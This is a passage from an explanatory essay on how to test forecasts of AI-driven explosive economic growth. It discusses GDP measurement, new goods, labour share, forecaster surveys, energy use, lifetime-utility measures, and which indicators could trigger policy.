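where c is the quantity of each good and p is a negative number that reflects how poorly one good substitutes for another. If prices are proportional to marginal utilities, real GDP rises in exact proportion to U. They then estimate how much automation could raise GDP if some tasks remained human. With 10% of tasks left to humans and what they regard as a realistic value of p, GDP could rise about 3,000-fold. With 25% and a pessimistic value, it could still rise eightfold.

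This is a strong reply to the objection about human-made goods, but it does not answer Trammell. GDP tracks utility here because the function is homothetic, which is the assumption he disputes. The function also has a fixed list of goods, and utility is zero if people have none of some group of them, so it cannot describe an economy that functioned before those goods existed.

Their conclusion may still be right for other reasons. Trammell's two-good example assumes that people consume everything they produce at once, but real GDP also includes investment. If machines made up a fifth of all spending and their production doubled every year, they would add 20 percentage points to real GDP growth even if consumption did not grow. Growth would stay well above today's rate, though below 30%, for as long as people kept investing that much.

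Trammell claims only that slow growth is possible. In 2025 he wrote that he would be surprised if the effect of new goods alone outweighed the acceleration from automation, and that new goods could just as well add to the acceleration. If productivity in good 2 had grown by 200% a year after year 14 instead of standing still, real GDP growth would have approached 200%, twice the rate without the new good.

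## How, then, should forecasts of explosive growth be tested?

The forecast of explosive growth would have come true as worded if gross world product grew by 30% in a year and ended the year 30% above its earlier peak. Anyone testing the forecast should still check that infrequent calculation had not inflated the growth figure.

A figure far below 30% is harder to interpret. AI might be too weak to replace most workers, or businesses might be slow to adopt it. A scarce good might hold back the rest of the economy. Statisticians might have missed the growth, or people might have moved their spending to new goods whose quantities grow slowly. A forecaster who may pick any of these explanations afterwards can never be proved wrong, but each explanation has other implications that people can check.

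| Why real GDP growth stayed low | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| AI is too weak | Machines fail at much paid work even where cost and law are no obstacle |
| Adoption is slow | Machines can do the work at a competitive price, but few businesses use them |
| Something scarce holds output back | A growing share of spending goes to an existing good in fixed supply, or to human labour |
| Statisticians missed the growth | Recalculation with better price data raises the growth rate a great deal |
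| People moved to new goods | Better price data change little, older goods become abundant, and spending moves to machine-made goods that did not exist before |

The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, would help most in distinguishing weak AI from a shift to new goods. Trammell and Korinek conclude that it falls towards zero once machines can replace workers throughout the economy. In the two-good example, the owners of machines would receive nearly all income even while real GDP grew by 1.5% a year. If workers still earned half of national income, it would be hard to attribute slow growth to new goods that machines make. The labour share also needs no deflator, because it compares two sums of money from the same year. The exception is a special case in Trammell and Korinek where machines build more machines without help, but makers of consumer goods always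 pay workers the same fraction of their costs. Consumption can then grow rapidly while the labour share stays constant.

Measurement error takes longer to check. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes a study in which two MIT scholars used AI to read nearly a century of Sears catalogues and adjust prices for quality. Their index implies that consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, or 4.2% a year, compared with 10.3-fold, or 2.6% a year, on existing indexes. The correction is large, but an error of that size is far too small to hide explosive growth, and the correction came decades after the period it covers.

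A forecaster can make the prediction testable by stating in advance when machines will be able to do nearly all work, how fast their number will then grow, and how fast published GDP will grow. If the machines arrive and multiply as predicted but GDP grows by only 5% a year, the forecast about machines was right and the GDP forecast was wrong. Erdil and Besiroglu's fallback, that GDP is only a proxy for the transformation, would not make the GDP forecast correct.

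### Trammell's odds

Trammell thinks that full automation will probably happen. If it does, his interquartile range for the peak growth rate of real GDP is between 10 times and 1 trillion times today's rate. He counts only growth that lasts until the economy is at least ten times as large.

Trammell's central case comes from biology. Octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he sees no reason why machines supplied by a whole economy should be slower. If people saved a fifth of output, growth would be 5,000,000% a year, more than a million times a rate of 2%. But growth after full automation could also be slower than it is today. Trammell also finds it plausible that regulation and slow adoption would hold growth back for two or three decades. After 25 years of 30% growth, real GDP would be about 700 times as large, and he has no idea whether people that rich would want more of the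 same goods or a greater variety.

He also sees about a one-in-three chance that a good in fixed supply holds GDP back permanently before growth has risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and the human touch. Adding the bottom quarter of his range for full automation gives

1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

so his median peak is about ten times today's rate. Ten times the 2% of rich countries is 20%, which falls short of explosive growth, and ten times the world economy's roughly 3% lands exactly on the threshold. Someone who expects full automation can therefore regard explosive growth of real GDP as little better than a coin toss.

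Some of these bottlenecks would disappear if governments banned the purchases that cause them. Trammell points out that if nobody could pay for human labour or rent a beach, real GDP would grow explosively again, although people would be worse off. Passing the threshold therefore doesn't show that a society chose well.

### What forecasters are asked

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Trammell, collected forecasts of annual US GDP growth for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the participants were 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year. The economists expected 3.5% if AI progress to 2030 turned out to be rapid.

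In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and do them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. This is somewhat short of full automation, and the scenario specifies what AI can do but not how widely businesses use it. One economist might forecast 3.5% growth because of slow adoption and another because spending shifts to new goods, and readers couldn't tell the reason from the number alone. Karger and colleagues list the reasons economists gave for staying close to past trends, and a shift of spending to new goods is not among them. Economists cited historical growth rates, slow adoption, demographics, policy responses, infrastructure bottlenecks and the record of earlier general-purpose technologies.

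The omission matters because Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it would arrive. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition does count new products, but a shift towards slow-growing ones could still make the forecast fail. Some forecasting questions leave GDP out. According to Trammell and Korinek, the median forecast on the platform Metaculus in 2025 was that AI would be able to perform any intellectual task at human level by 2033. The outcome will show whether AI fell short of that level, but not how it affected growth.

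### The figures in late 2026

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued for a year. The economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months, whereas explosive growth would require 6.8% every quarter. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, cites an early estimate of 2.9% for the following quarter.

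Productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, as Newsroom America reported in *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing it rose by only 0.3%. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the increase over the whole year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Later figures may be higher, because these came out before BEA raised its GDP estimate by 0.9 percentage points, but productivity also grows this fast in a good year in an ordinary economy.

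In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a growth explosion. If machines were starting to replace workers in general, growth and capital's share of income should be rising, and information technology should be a rapidly growing share of all capital. He found no rise in growth and no surge in the share of information technology. Capital's share of income had risen modestly at most, for reasons that need not involve AI, and machines still needed workers. Trammell and Korinek report that data up to 2025 do not change these conclusions. They also found little evidence in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment that machines were starting to drive growth by themselves.

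All of these tests could come out negative shortly before an explosion. Trammell and Korinek warn that if AI automates AI research first, progress could accelerate without showing up in conventional economic indicators. Information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US GDP. But they estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months, and five more years at the same rate would bring it to more than 600 million virtual researchers.

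Measures of AI research would give earlier warning. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has roughly halved each year, and a much faster fall would suggest that AI was speeding up its own development. Another measure is the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that this length doubles about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. AI progress has therefore sped up while GDP growth has stayed in its normal range. Growth in the rest of the economy need not speed up too, because AI research may run short of data that only real-world activity can supply.

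### Growth at old prices

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that real GDP has grown smoothly through several technological revolutions because economists value past output at recent prices. Goods that have become cheap count for little at those prices, even if they mattered a great deal at the time. He was criticising a common argument that AI will change the world gradually because real GDP grew smoothly through those earlier revolutions. He expected real GDP to look smooth even after a sudden jump in AI, because things that AI had not made cheaper, such as paintings by the old masters, would dominate the figures.

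This describes GDP measured at a single set of recent prices better than it describes chain-weighted GDP. Wentworth is right that a smooth GDP curve is poor evidence of gradual technical change, since a good can become thousands of times cheaper while its share of spending shrinks to almost nothing. But his argument does not show that GDP would stay smooth if AI transformed goods that people kept spending heavily on.

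Wentworth proposed judging how strange the future will look by valuing its output at today's prices, reasoning that GDP at 1960 prices shows how strange today would look to someone in 1960. Trammell objected that if somebody found a way to make caviar cheaply, and a car that ran on it, output at this year's prices could grow enormously without the world looking strange at all. Jess Riedel made the same point with transistors. A transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and manufacturers now make almost a sextillion a year. At the 1949 price, a year's production would be worth about a trillion trillion dollars, roughly ten billion times the world's annual output.

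Riedel also considered the reverse calculation, which counts how many times over a future economy could produce everything today's economy makes. In the long run, the result depends on whichever item in today's basket is hardest to produce more cheaply, so one such item could keep measured growth low even if production of all the others were transformed.

### Energy and machines

Physical quantities can be measured without prices, so a rapid rise in them would be visible whatever index formula was used to calculate GDP. Trammell suggests energy consumption as a measure of how quickly humanity is using up the resources available to it in the universe. According to Trammell and Korinek, people now consume energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Starting from that fraction, consumption would match the sunlight after about 33 years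 if it grew by 30% a year, or about 430 years if it grew by 2%.

However, energy use is a poor measure of what people gain. A better vaccine hardly affects it, and a machine that does twice the work with the same power doesn't change it. Counting machines tests the model of self-replicating machines more directly. If the machines that can build and run an economy doubled in number every 2.6 years, the model's 30% growth would be under way regardless of real GDP. The count would have to cover the whole supply chain, because a single product, such as the transistor, can multiply enormously without transforming the economy.

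### Measuring lives instead of output

Trammell and Jones start from how much people will pay to stay alive. Suppose 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,370 a year to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. Together they want $13.7 million for one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and $13.7 million is the US Department of Transportation's latest figure.

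The sum rises when life gets better and people have more to lose. It also rises when an additional dollar means less to them, through inflation or because they are richer. To separate these effects, Trammell and Jones use the interest rate. People who plan ahead save until a dollar spent now is worth as much to them as a dollar saved with interest and spent later. The value of an additional dollar must therefore fall each year by the interest rate, less the discount rate at which people prefer present wellbeing to future wellbeing. It follows that

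growth in lifetime utility = growth in the value of a statistical life + discount rate − interest rate

where lifetime utility is the wellbeing that people can expect over the rest of their lives. The formula works with ordinary dollars, so it needs no deflator, and it takes in new goods, better health and even freedom, as far as these make people value their lives more.

In slides presented in March 2026, Trammell and Jones estimate that lifetime utility in the United States grew by 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year between 1940 and 2024, making it about seven times as high. Their published paper puts the increase at more than fivefold. Conventional methods, which infer utility from growth in consumption, give only about a doubling.

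The estimate is sensitive to the interest rate used. Each percentage point added to the rate lowers estimated annual growth by a point, which over 84 years divides the final level by 2.3. The slides use a rate one point above that on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. If the right rate is four points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940, according to the paper. Even with the preferred rate, the slides show a fall of 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024, which is hard to reconcile with longer lives and better goods. City Journal calls the measure a useful exercise but doubts that it will replace GDP soon.

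The formula would be even less reliable during a growth explosion. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, the interest rate equals the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, so if each machine builds 1.5 others, the interest rate is 150%. The formula would then subtract one very large number from another, and a small percentage error in either could be larger than the difference between them.

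### Choosing a trigger for policy

Trammell proposed in 2025 that governments agree in advance on policies that take effect when an indicator passes a set threshold, because legislatures may act too slowly once AI speeds up everything else. People who disagree about whether AI will destroy wages might still agree on a basic income that starts only if capital's share of national income passes 80%. If the trigger were GDP growth of 30% instead, payments might never begin in an economy that had automated all work and shifted to new goods. They might also begin while wages were rising fast, which Trammell and Korinek consider possible if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers.

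Limits on the use of natural resources could depend on energy consumption. The Trammell and Jones measure is better for judging, decades later, whether people's lives improved. Trammell tentatively allows that real GDP growth may be a fair guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people pay attention to goods roughly in proportion to their spending on them.

GDP could be the most harmful trigger for rules on dangerous AI. Trammell and Korinek note that both people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who doubt it use AI's power to raise growth as a proxy for its power to do harm. If AI research accelerates inside a few companies first, a rule tied to GDP would take effect too late. A rule tied to tests of what AI systems can do, or to the share of AI research they do themselves, could take effect while GDP was still growing 2 or 3% a year.
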